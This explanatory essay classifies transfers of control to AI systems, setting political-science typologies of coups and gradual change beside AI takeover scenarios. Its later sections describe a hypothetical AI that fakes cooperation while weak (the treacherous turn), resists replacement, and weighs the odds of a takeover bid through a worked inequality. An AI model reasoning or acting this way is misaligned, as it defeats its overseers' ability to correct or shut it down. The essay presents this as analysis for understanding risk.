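# Abrupt and gradual transfers of control to advanced AI systems, and how to classify them

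## What does it mean for control to pass to AI systems?

A transfer of control to AI systems happens when these systems come to make consequential decisions that humans used to make, such as how a state spends its money, whom its police arrest and whether it goes to war. The term covers transfers of any speed or cause. No whole society has yet gone through one, so researchers mostly reason from imagined cases, which differ greatly in how long the transfer takes.

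Suppose an AI system with access to a country's computer networks takes one week to take over the telephone exchanges, the payment system and the channels that carry the army's orders. The cabinet is governing when the week begins, but by the end of it the instructions that ministers still issue no longer reach anyone who could carry them out.

Suppose instead that a government buys AI systems for its tax office, finds that they work well, and over ten years extends them to benefits, procurement, border checks and the drafting of laws. The officials who used to do this work retire. In the tenth year, ministers want to change how the state taxes small firms. They discover that no official can explain how the software applies the present rules, and that switching it off would stop pension payments. Nobody has seized control, and the change would be hard to date.

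Control has plainly passed to AI systems in the first country. The second case is less clear, because pensions go out on time and ministers mostly get what they ask for. Whether the ministers have lost control depends on what control is.

### Control, and how people lose it

Writers on AI risk often use the phrase "loss of control" but seldom define control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper notes that the phrase usually means people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. Under its own definition, people are in control when they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway do not count, so nobody controls the sunrise. Success by luck, such as winning a fair lottery, does not count either.

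To have control, whoever sets the goals (a person, a company, a state, perhaps a sufficiently autonomous AI) needs four things. First, they must be able to set and change goals. Second, they must be able to observe the situation, decide and intervene, repeatedly, until they reach the goal or drop it. Third, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, a condition Chin and colleagues take from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety. Fourth, the parts of the organisation must pursue goals that fit those of the whole. A delivery company loses control of its deliveries if its driver steals the parcels, even if the truck works and the driver is competent.

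A government is in control of a particular goal if the goal is plausible and the government has some means reliable enough to reach it. It can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even when one is a step towards the other.

For the government in the ten-year case, this gives the slightly awkward result that it has kept control of its old goals but lost control of its new ones. For the goal of paying this month's pensions, f is "yes", with AI systems among the means. Without the AI systems f would be "no", but that only shows that the government depends on them, as it also depends on electricity. The ministers have, however, lost the ability to change their goals. Chin and colleagues describe how this can happen to any organisation. It buys an expensive AI system that serves its current goals, and when those goals change, altering or replacing the system proves prohibitively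 expensive, or replacing it proves practically impossible.

People can lose control without an AI system gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* reports that in December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service, and an outage of more than 13 hours followed. Customers who relied on the service could not do what they had planned, but Kiro gained no control. Similarly, when courts receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can check, nobody gains the control they lose. Human losses and AI gains are separate quantities, so someone who watches only for an AI system gathering power will miss these cases.

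The definition is so broad that an outage at a cloud provider and the end of self-government differ only in degree. Chin and colleagues let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", and they accept that losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. To distinguish these cases, we need to ask who has lost control and at what level. When a driver skids off the road and loses control of a truck, the company can still deliver the goods by sending a replacement. For a whole society, the level that matters is the highest one, where people decide what kind of future they want and can still change their minds.

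### AI takeover

Researchers use "AI takeover" only for transfers of control after which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. Such systems are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals other than those people want them to pursue. Misalignment can arise because developers trained a system towards the wrong objective, or because the system picked up some other goal during training.

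This definition describes an end state. It doesn't specify how long the transfer took, how many systems took part, or whether anyone used force, so people who classify takeovers treat speed as a separate variable. If the definition required a fast transfer, it would exclude slow cases before anyone examined them.

Both of the imagined countries could end in a takeover, then, though neither has to. The week-long seizure is one if the system's goals are bad for people, as they very likely would be if it had to cut the army's lines of command to pursue them. The ten-year government has suffered one only if the software decides the questions that matter most and its goals have come apart from the public's. A state that AI systems ran entirely, and ran as its citizens wished, would have gone through a transfer of control without a takeover. (One may doubt that the citizens could be sure of the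 difference.)

### Four things that "sudden" may describe

People who call a transition sudden may mean the growth of AI capability, the transfer of control, the moment people notice, or the point of no return. These can happen at different speeds and times.

Takeoff is the growth of AI capability from roughly human level to far above it. A quick takeoff need not mean a quick transfer of control, because AI may be able to do a job years before it is actually used to do it. Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *My AI Opinions* estimates this "diffusion gap", which it defines as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. The essay gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten, on the grounds that spreading a technology through a society is very hard. It also allows that the gap could close fast if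 AI became superintelligent at organising its own adoption. These are one writer's guesses, and they concern jobs, which are an imperfect proxy for decisions. A country could hand most of its clerical work to AI while people still made every important decision. It could also let AI decide when to launch its missiles, with almost no effect on employment.

People can be slow to notice that control has passed to an AI system. Klarna, a payments company, replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI assistant. By the company's figures, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for its human staff. According to Chin and colleagues, Klarna mistook faster handling of easy cases for an overall improvement. The poor handling of unusual cases came to light later, and the chief executive conceded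 that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire. Klarna noticed late but could still recruit people who knew how to do the work. The government in the ten-year case may notice only when a minister asks for a change and nobody can make it, so the loss of control will feel sudden even though the transfer was gradual.

The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer regain control. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that this is the date worth forecasting, and that it may come years before any AI is visibly in charge. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers will soon build and release their own. Conquest might take years more, but in his view the outcome is already settled. In another example, the point of no return comes before takeoff and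 requires no superhuman AI. AI is still weak at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

How convincing the persuasion example is depends on whose ability to turn back is in question. Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. In the example, those people have lost their influence, but humanity could still turn back if a government changed its mind for its own reasons. The date also depends on what means are available, since twenty governments acting together might be able to reverse a step that no single parliament can. There may also be no single date. Kokotajlo allows that influence could be lost over several years, and that this may already have begun.

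For all four, a transition is abrupt when it happens too fast for the people and institutions that would have to notice it and respond, and gradual when it leaves them enough time, whether or not they use it. Elapsed time alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a transition is abrupt. A month is a long time for a bank's security team but very little for a legislature that needs two years to pass a law.

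### What people mean by a fast takeoff

"Fast takeoff" has several meanings, even when a discussion is only about capability. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* surveys how the term is used. Its author wrote it after asking people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff to be specific and finding that they often meant something quite unexpected.

The oldest dispute in the survey is about how concentrated the growth would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which a single AI quickly becomes too capable for the rest of the world to control. He first proposed that this would happen through recursive self-improvement, where an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at making the next improvement. The economist Robin Hanson objected that no one project would get so far ahead of the others. People often call his position slow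 takeoff, which is misleading because he has also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in size within months.

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoff by the time between a system of roughly human level and one vastly more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Takeoff is fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defines takeoff by economic output. He calls it slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in the history of the world economy. Neither of his labels covers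 a world in which output never doubles within a single year, which some sceptics expect.

The same takeoff can be both fast and slow under these definitions, so two people could agree on every event and still disagree about its speed. Suppose world output doubles between 2030 and 2034. In 2035 one laboratory's system goes from human level to far beyond humanity's combined abilities in four days, and in 2036 output doubles within the year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, because the four-year doubling came first, but fast by Bostrom's, because the system's rise took only four days.

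Other definitions in the survey are based on predictability. In a continuous takeoff, AI develops roughly as people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. Critics pointed out that a curve can be continuous and still very steep, and that a forecaster who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have missed the industrial revolution. Tobias Baumann proposed tracking the share of world economic activity attributable to autonomous AI systems, and possibly measuring its rise in "political time", which adjusts for how fast society is changing. More recent forecasters use named milestones. Those in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) include the Automated Coder, which fully automates coding, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

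Some of these definitions cover more than capability. Yudkowsky's definition of a hard takeoff includes the world's inability to control the system, so loss of control is already part of it. Baumann's, which uses share of economic activity, comes closer to measuring how much work has been handed over to AI than how much its abilities have grown. Anyone who adopts either definition and then concludes that fast takeoff leads to fast loss of control has assumed much of the conclusion. Defining takeoff by capability alone leaves its link to the transfer of control open to argument.

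### Why anyone classifies transitions

Classifying transfers of control is useful if it changes what people do, and one thing it changes is which warning signs they look for. If an AI system seizes control over a week, the useful signs have to appear beforehand, in tests of the system or in smaller incidents with similar systems, because a few days in there is little left to learn that anyone could act on. If control passes over ten years, there are many signs, but they are mundane, such as how often officials overrule the software, how many of them could do the job without it, and what it would cost to change supplier. No single figure looks like an emergency, and each has an innocent explanation.

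The time available for action differs too. Kokotajlo was concerned with career plans. Someone who trains for eight years to work on AI risk has wasted the effort if the point of no return comes in year five, even if AI systems do not visibly take command until year twelve. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that people should focus more on when they can still do something about a catastrophe than on when it occurs. A law that takes six years to draft, pass and enforce would also come too late.

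Abrupt and gradual transfers also differ in who has to act against them. Only the developer's staff, data centre operators and the security services are in a position to help against a seizure. Slow dependence has to be countered by ministers, procurement officers, auditors and voters, most of whom have never thought of themselves as guarding against anything. Chin and colleagues advise organisations to introduce AI systems in reversible steps and to roll a system back if it does worse than what it replaced. This is good advice for a tax office with ten years to adapt, but it would do little for a cabinet with only days to respond. Some precautions help in both cases. A treasury whose staff can still pay pensions without the software has a way out of dependence and a fallback in a seizure, provided it keeps those staff through the years when they look like a waste of money.

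## How do scholars of politics classify changes of power?

Writers on AI takeover borrow words such as "coup" and "rebellion" from political science, where scholars have disputed their meaning for decades. Political scientists classify changes of power mainly by who acts, whom they act against and whether they break the law. Only some definitions include speed, and most do not specify how much must change.

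### Coups

In 1970 the political scientist Claude Welch described the coup d'état as a clear event that is easy to date. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, thought this was too optimistic. They compared 14 earlier studies and found that these differed over who can carry out a coup and by what means. They defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to remove the country's chief executive. Most scholars now follow this definition, according to Zhu (2024) in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

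Many events that look like coups fail one part of this test. When Nepalese police revolted against their officers over poor rations, it was a mutiny because they never challenged the prime minister. The Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 was a foreign invasion. The overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mosaddeq in 1953 does count as a coup because Iranians carried it out, even though it probably would not have happened without the CIA. In 2008 a Thai general advised his prime minister to step down, but this was not a coup attempt because giving such advice is legal. Powell and Thyne also exclude plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse for repression.

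Civilians can attempt a coup, and a coup can take place without any deaths. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted one in 1962 and failed because he could not win enough army support. A scholar who counted only military coups would miss attempts like his and overestimate how often coups succeed.

The definition has no time limit, but Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful only if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 therefore failed. Powell and Thyne admit that one week is "somewhat arbitrary". They considered a rule that Rosemary O'Kane had used, under which a coup succeeds if it installs a government of the conspirators' choosing, but this requires knowing what the conspirators wanted. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 held elections and banned members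 of the military from standing, so it is unclear whether they failed to install their own government or succeeded in removing the old one. The seven-day rule is more reliable than guessing at motives, though it counts a junta that falls on the eighth day as a success.

To build their dataset, Powell and Thyne merged the earlier lists into 2,141 entries, many of them duplicates, and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They found no evidence for 171 alleged coups. Another 167 involved no open attempt to take power, and 153 were fighting by rebels or insurgents. This left 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227, just under half, succeeded.

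They have kept adding to the list since. Zhu's copy of the data, which runs to 2024, has 491 attempts and 245 successes. On 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced that larger updates in the following weeks would bring substantial revisions, so any current total is provisional.

Two careful teams covering roughly the same decades can also disagree about hundreds of events, even though coups are supposed to be sudden and conspicuous. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. Powell and Thyne would exclude the conspiracies on principle, but without them the Cline Center still has 880 events, far more than their list contains. The Cline Center's period starts five years earlier, but that can hardly explain most of the gap, and the rest presumably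 comes from its wider range of categories.

### Self-coups

A leader already in office can also seize power illegally, by taking powers that belong to someone else. In April 1992 Peru's elected president, Alberto Fujimori, sent troops to close the congress and suspended the constitution. Scholars call this a self-coup, an autogolpe or an executive coup. Powell and Thyne removed 52 such events from their list of possible coups, because a sitting executive cannot unseat himself.

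Counts of self-coups depend heavily on whether the definition requires them to be sudden. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) counts only rapid, illegal power grabs in which the leader takes a direct part and weakens the institutions that constrain him, and finds 147 between 1950 and 2022. In *Incumbent takeovers*, Baturo and Tolstrup (2023) drop the requirement of speed and count any expansion of power driven by the leader, in both democracies and autocracies. They find 495 takeovers by 279 leaders between 1918 and 2019. Their period is longer, but they also include protracted cases such as Hugo Chávez's in Venezuela, during which the country changed from one type of regime to another.

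Zhu instead separates the expansion of power, where a leader takes on new powers, from its extension, where a leader stays on after he should have left, and counts only the second. By this definition, 87 of 110 attempts from 1945 to 2024 succeeded, or 79%, compared with about 50% of coups. The difference makes sense because an incumbent already controls the police and the state broadcaster. But some of it may come from gaps in the record, since a president who suggests a third term and quietly drops the idea leaves less evidence than a colonel whose coup fails.

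*Towards a Better Understanding of the Underlying Conditions of Coups in Africa* (E-International Relations, 2021) reports a similar proportion for Africa, where sitting presidents tampered with term limits in at least 14 countries in a little over a decade, and tried but failed in five more. Zhu finds that leaders who overstay by these means tend to remain in power longer than leaders who come to power through a coup.

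### Rebellions and revolutions

Insiders carry out coups and self-coups. A rebellion is open, organised defiance of authority by people who are subject to it, and rebels need not want to govern. In the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794, farmers in western Pennsylvania took up arms against a federal tax on spirits. They wanted to end the tax and had no plan to replace President Washington. Other rebels want a province to secede or a landlord to lower the rent, so a rebellion can succeed completely and still leave the same people in charge of the state.

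Outsiders can also bring down a government without taking its place. In 1960 student protests and riots in South Korea led President Syngman Rhee to resign. Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup, because nobody within the government tried to seize power. The distinction does not depend on speed. A rebellion can collapse in an afternoon or last half a century, as the FARC insurgency in Colombia did.

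Revolutions are harder to define because the word covers both a struggle and its result. The sociologist Charles Tilly separated the two. A revolutionary situation exists when at least two groups make incompatible claims to control the state, and a significant part of the population accepts each claim. A revolutionary outcome is a transfer of state power to a new ruling coalition. Paris had a revolutionary situation without a lasting outcome in the spring of 1871. The Commune governed the city for about two months, defying the national government, until the army crushed it. Russia had both in 1917. Through the summer, the Provisional Government and the soviets, the councils of workers and soldiers, each claimed authority, and in the autumn the Bolsheviks took power. By Tilly's definitions, a swift palace coup may produce a new ruling coalition with hardly any revolutionary situation, because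 most citizens learn of the contest after it is over.

Theda Skocpol, another sociologist, used a much stricter definition in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979). She defined a social revolution as a rapid and basic transformation of both a country's state and its class structure, carried out partly through revolts from below. If the state changes but the class structure does not, the revolution is only political. Her three main cases are France, Russia and China.

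Skocpol's definition therefore requires both speed and depth, but she counts changes that take decades as rapid. The Chinese revolution began with the fall of the last dynasty in 1911, and the Communists took Beijing in 1949. Thirty-eight years is fast for replacing a landowning class that had existed for many centuries, though it would be very slow for a coup and may not have seemed fast to people living through it.

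### Taking power by legal steps

Leaders can also accumulate power without a coup. *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), an essay by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, is the standard account. She defines backsliding as the state-led weakening or elimination of the institutions that sustain a democracy. The definition doesn't specify speed or method, so it covers coups as well as slower forms of backsliding.

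Bermeo argues that the common ways of undermining democracy have changed since the Cold War. Three dramatic forms have become rarer: classic coups by officers who set no date for leaving power, executive coups by elected leaders, and blatant fraud on election day. Three others have become more common. In a promissory coup, the leaders claim to be defending democracy and promise early elections. In strategic manipulation of elections, the government gives itself an advantage long before anyone votes, for instance by restricting the opposition's access to the media. In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, usually through parliaments, courts or referendums.

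In Hungary, for example, Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution by itself. It adopted a new constitution the following year and lowered the compulsory retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which opened many senior posts at once. A parliament may lawfully do such things, and other countries have early retirement for judges. These changes had their effect because they accumulated and because one party chose them all.

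In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown*, Cleary and Öztürk distinguish backsliding from military coups and from executive coups like Fujimori's. They also treat the breakdown of democracy as a further event that backsliding may or may not lead to. A country can lose checks on its government for years and still hold an election that the government could lose.

The evidence that coups have declined is strong. Powell and Thyne's original list averages about seven and a half attempts a year. Between their 2010 figure and Zhu's for 2024, the total rose by only 34, or about two and a half a year, although corrections to older entries could account for part of the difference. Waldner and Lust (2018), in *Unwelcome Change*, also report a fall in both military coups and self-coups since 1990, and describe these routes to democratic breakdown as less conventional but not obsolete. The coups in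 West Africa from 2020 onwards support that caution. The danger to democracies may not have fallen as much as the number of coups, since leaders may reach similar ends by other means.

Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg tested this with data from V-Dem, a project that scores countries on democracy. In *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019), they looked for every period since 1900 in which a country's score for electoral democracy fell by at least a tenth of the full scale. They call such a period an episode of autocratization, whether it lasts one year or fifteen. The recent episodes mainly affect democracies and happen gradually, under an appearance of legality. Lührmann and Lindberg also found that the declines had been fairly mild until then, and that the share of countries that were democracies was still close to its highest ever.

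A slow decline in democracy is harder to resist than a coup because, as Bermeo points out, it is particularly difficult to act in democracy's defence when a situation is fluid and ill-defined. Citizens who see a tank in front of parliament all know at once that something is wrong, but opposition parties can disagree in good faith about whether it is time to call people into the streets over a bill on judicial pensions. The government can also answer that an elected parliament passed the bill, a procedure that supporters of democracy spent decades promoting. Bermeo nevertheless finds it somewhat encouraging that leaders feel obliged to work through elections and laws, which she attributes to the advance of democratic norms.

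### Speed and depth as separate axes

Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, who study how economic institutions develop, proposed asking two separate questions about a change in the opening chapter of *Beyond Continuity* (2005). The first is how the change proceeds (incrementally or abruptly), and the second is what results from it (continuity or discontinuity). They were objecting to the assumption that fast changes are deep and slow ones shallow. They argued that scholars of the rich capitalist countries expected real change to come as a rupture, so these scholars tended to record everything else as minor adjustment and understated how much had changed. Streeck and Thelen had political economies in mind, but political history provides examples of all four combinations just as readily.

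| | The result is continuity | The result is discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| **The process is incremental** | *Reproduction by adaptation.* The United States grows from 13 states to 50, and each new state takes two seats in the same Senate. | *Gradual transformation.* Power in Britain moves over two centuries from the monarch to ministers who answer to the House of Commons. |
| **The process is abrupt** | *Survival and return.* Germany's social insurance of the 1880s outlives the Empire, the Nazi dictatorship and military occupation. | *Breakdown and replacement.* The Bolsheviks take power in Russia in 1917 and build a new state. |

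The British monarchy's loss of power is the clearest example of a protracted transformation, in which power changes hands through many small steps, some of them important but none decisive. No monarch has refused assent to a bill since Queen Anne did so in 1708. Every bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, so the formal rules look much as they did, but other people now decide which bills become law.

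People find the "survival and return" cell the strangest because it contains upheavals that leave an institution much as it was. The new arrangements may end up doing the same job as the old ones under another name, or a reform may leave people worse off, so they bring the old arrangement back.

Many coups belong in this cell too. In June 1970 the commanders of Argentina's armed forces deposed President Onganía, a general, and installed another general, Levingston. The president changed within a day, but the military regime continued. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) has coding rules that separate the coups in Powell and Thyne's list that only changed a regime's leaders from those that ended the regime. A scholar who used the raw list as a record of deep political change would wrongly include Onganía's fall and miss cases in which a sitting leader slowly dismantled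 the constitution.

How deep a change goes also depends on the institution being examined. For example, German social insurance shows continuity across 1945, but the German state does not. There is no fixed point at which many small steps become an abrupt change, either. Treating speed and depth as separate axes still requires these judgements, but it prevents the judgement about speed from determining the one about depth.

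### How gradual change works

Streeck and Thelen were most interested in gradual transformation, and described several ways in which it happens. Four of them have become standard.

*Displacement* occurs when a subordinate arrangement slowly becomes dominant. *Characterising institutional change* (2011), a blog summary of their chapter, gives the liberalisation of some markets in the 1980s as an example. Liberal rules were already partly present in these economies, and reformers activated them.

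In *layering*, people add new elements to an institution without removing the old ones, and the additions gradually change how the whole institution works. For example, from 1974 the US Congress allowed workers to open individual retirement accounts with tax advantages, while keeping Social Security, the public pension. As the private accounts grew, better-off workers came to depend less on Social Security and had less reason to defend it.

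*Drift* happens when nobody updates an institution while the world around it changes. Congress raised the federal minimum wage to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and then left it unchanged. By 2024, inflation had cut its purchasing power by about a third, though no legislator had voted for a cut.

In *conversion*, people turn an existing institution to a new purpose. A German law of 1897 gave chambers of craftsmen authority over apprenticeships, partly to strengthen independent artisans as a conservative counterweight to the socialist labour movement. Thelen traces how trade unions later came to help run the training system that grew from this law, and were keen to protect it.

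(Streeck and Thelen add a fifth mode, exhaustion, in which an institution withers away. It fits less well with the others, since it ends in collapse.)

These modes leave different traces. Layering requires somebody to pass a law or sign a contract, so an observer can see it in official documents, though each addition may look harmless. Drift produces no such documents because it consists of decisions that people did not make. In conversion, the text may stay the same while its use changes, so an observer can notice the change only by watching what the institution does. A constitution's wording is therefore weak evidence that power still lies where the constitution assigns it.

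### Borderline cases

Scholars still disagree about particular events, usually because one element of a definition is missing or uncertain. On the night of 28 August 2026, soldiers from Niger's army attacked the airport in the country's capital. The title of the Egmont Institute's *Moody Mutiny or Coup Attempt in Niger* (2026) names the two possible classifications. The attack was a coup attempt if the soldiers meant to remove the head of the ruling junta, and a mutiny if they only had grievances against their commanders. An attack on an airport is consistent with either motive. Powell and Thyne tentatively list it as a coup attempt.

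The legality of Zimbabwe's 2017 change of power was uncertain. The army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home but denied that it was staging a coup, and he resigned after a week of political pressure. The army had a reason to deny it, since regional organisations suspend governments that come to power by force. E-International Relations classifies the event as a soft coup, one of the "coups that are not coups".

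When President Idriss Déby of Chad died in April 2021, the army installed his son in place of the constitutional successor. E-International Relations calls this a dynastic coup. Officers took control of the state illegally and within hours, but it is hard to see how this fits the wording of Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup, because there was no sitting executive left to unseat.

The storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 is hard to classify. It does not fit the definition of a coup, because most of the crowd held no position in the state and the sitting president was the intended beneficiary. Whether it was part of an attempted self-coup depends on what President Trump himself did and intended. The Cline Center issued a separate statement on the case, which it updated in December 2022.

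Governments have practical reasons to care about the label. Under Section 7008, the United States may not give direct aid to a government whose leader was overthrown in a military coup, unless it invokes a national security waiver. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a guide for US officials, warns that declaring a coup too early can turn a shaky attempt into an accomplished fact, but if Washington waits too long, other officers may conclude that it has accepted the result. The guide also notes that US influence is greatest at the first signs of democratic erosion, before there is any event to which the law could apply.

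## How could AI systems take control abruptly?

Most accounts of an abrupt takeover begin with a single AI system that becomes more capable than everyone who might oppose it. Bostrom gave the standard version in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), restated it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both books claim that an AI could grow strong enough to take control, and that a system with that goal would show little sign of it before then. The second claim is the reason to expect a takeover without warning, even if the system took years to become strong.

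### Bostrom's single-system scenario

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, describes his takeover scenario in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve its own design. Second, recursive self-improvement makes its abilities grow explosively. Third, it prepares covertly, behaving as its developers wish while they can still stop it. Fourth, it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

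Bostrom derives the explosive growth from a formula in which a system's rate of improvement equals "optimisation power", the skilled design effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it further. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but at the "crossover" the system starts to supply most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Bostrom also expects recalcitrance to fall. According to *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, he concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely but does not exclude a slow one.

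He lists six abilities that would matter most to a system seeking control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He calls an ability a superpower only if it far exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do in that field. A system would not need to start with all six, because one that was superhuman at AI research could use that skill to give itself the others.

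At the end of this growth the system has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. It might need only a small lead to begin with. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a lead could widen by itself, because once AI systems do the AI research, whoever has the best system also improves fastest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the paper quotes, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. Many who hold this view expect the winner to be a state or company that keeps its AI under control. Bostrom's scenario involves the same race, but the AI itself ends up with the advantage.

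In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom claims that such a system would reshape the world to suit its goals, at least "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures that people had arranged in advance. Summaries tend to omit these conditions.

### Cooperation while weak

The case for an abrupt takeover rests on what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a book excerpt, he imagines decades in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Engineers fix the faults with smarter software, accidents become less common, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. A research group then tests a seed AI in isolation. Its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent, so the researchers release it, and it turns on them.

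The researchers mistakenly treat good behaviour as evidence of good goals. *Treacherous Turn*, a short account of the idea, explains that a weak system with bad goals also has reason to cooperate. Below a certain level of capability, it gains more by trading with people than by fighting them, and it cannot resist if they decide to shut it down. Above that level, it can resist and would gain more by fighting. Suppose the researchers think there is a 20% chance that their system has bad goals. If a system with bad goals would pass every test as reliably as one with good goals, they should still put the chance at 20% after their system passes a hundred tests.

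A turn can also happen without earlier pretence. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For years the only way to do this is to be helpful and make money. Then the AI becomes intelligent enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it had no hidden plan, so even a perfect test of its intentions would have found nothing wrong.

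In either case, the point of no return comes when the system gains its decisive advantage, which may be some time before it does anything alarming. The open phase is short because that advantage has already settled the outcome.

### What a rational bid for power requires

Bostrom's system behaves like a strategist. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet for this description to fit, grouped under agency, motivation and incentives. A rational attempt to take control requires all of them.

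| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| **Agency:** the system can compare plans, and its plans drive its behaviour | A language model may be able to write a good plan on request, yet produce its other output without any planning |
| **Agency:** it carries its plans through | It drops the attempt halfway, like someone who resolves to go to the gym every day |
| **Agency:** the plans it considers include taking over | The idea never arises, as it never does for a person sent out for coffee |
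| **Motivation:** it cares about causing some outcome in the world | Power is no use to it as a means |
| **Motivation:** it cares about a long enough period | It gains nothing from a plan that takes a year if it cares only about the next five minutes |
| **Incentives:** it prefers its best takeover plan to its best alternative | It considers taking over and decides against it |

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet most of the agency conditions, because customers want AI that can run a company or a week-long software project. MIRI argues in *The Problem* that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing goals. If so, developers could not build AI that solves such problems without building AI that pursues goals.

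The case for the motivation conditions is weaker. Bostrom relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for such a wide range of goals that most goal-directed systems would seek it. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad says the leading arguments rest on this idea and disputes it. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments don't do enough to show that an AI would care about the distant future. For example, a company that trains a system to make money over the next year gives it a horizon of about a year. He also repeats a point he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that most arrangements of car parts do not make a working car, but engineers do not arrange them at random. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether developers can select an AI's motives as reliably as engineers arrange car parts.

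For incentives, he names five factors: how content the system is with its best peaceful option, how much it values having taken over, how much it dislikes the means, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it dislikes failing. He gives them in words, but they fit in one inequality. Let B be the value to the system of the peaceful option, S the value of a successful takeover after subtracting what it dislikes about the means, and F the value of a failed attempt. If S is greater than B and B is greater than F, the system gains by trying only if its probability of success, p, satisfies

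p > (B − F) / (S − F).

Suppose the system values a failed attempt to take control (F) at 0 and a successful one (S) at 100. If the peaceful option is worth 95, the system should try only if it is more than 95% sure of success. If the peaceful option is worth 5, it should try if it is more than 5% sure. If the peaceful option is worth more than 100, it should never try, however strong it becomes.

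The peaceful option includes waiting and trying later, which is why Bostrom's system stays quiet. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of success today and expects a 90% chance next year, but thinks there is an even chance that its developers will replace it before then. If it values peace and failure alike at 0, trying now is worth 5 and waiting is worth 45, so it waits. It would strike early only if it put its chance of lasting the year below about 6%. (Bostrom adds that a system might not mind replacement at all, if it expected its successor to have similar goals.)

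Carlsmith's main criticism of the classic argument is that it assumes a takeover so easy that most of these quantities stop mattering. Bostrom describes an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world to check and recheck that it has done so. The gain is tiny, so the plan makes sense only if it is practically certain to succeed and has no downside. A 1% risk of losing the paperclip in the attempt would make it a poor plan. If takeover is easy enough that thousands of routes are open, even an AI with a firm aversion to lying or killing might find one that avoids both, but perhaps not if there are only three. For systems that are strong but beatable, knowing that they have goals isn't enough to conclude that they will try to take over, because that also depends on details of those goals that nobody yet has.

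### The 2025 version

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not depend on the system taking a particular route. Their book describes how a takeover might go, but only as an example, as Astral Codex Ten notes in its *Book Review*. They compare controlling superintelligence with other engineering problems, where engineers usually fail before they succeed and can pay for another spacecraft if the first one crashes. Adler's review of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that they think superintelligence is different because, if the first attempt to control it fails, there may be nobody left to try again.

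All the practice therefore has to come from systems too weak to take over, and the lessons have to hold for the first system that is strong enough. *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes a remark that calls this the gap between Before and After and says that continuous progress does not remove it. Similarly, if engineers test a bridge with heavier and heavier lorries, there is still a first lorry that could bring it down.

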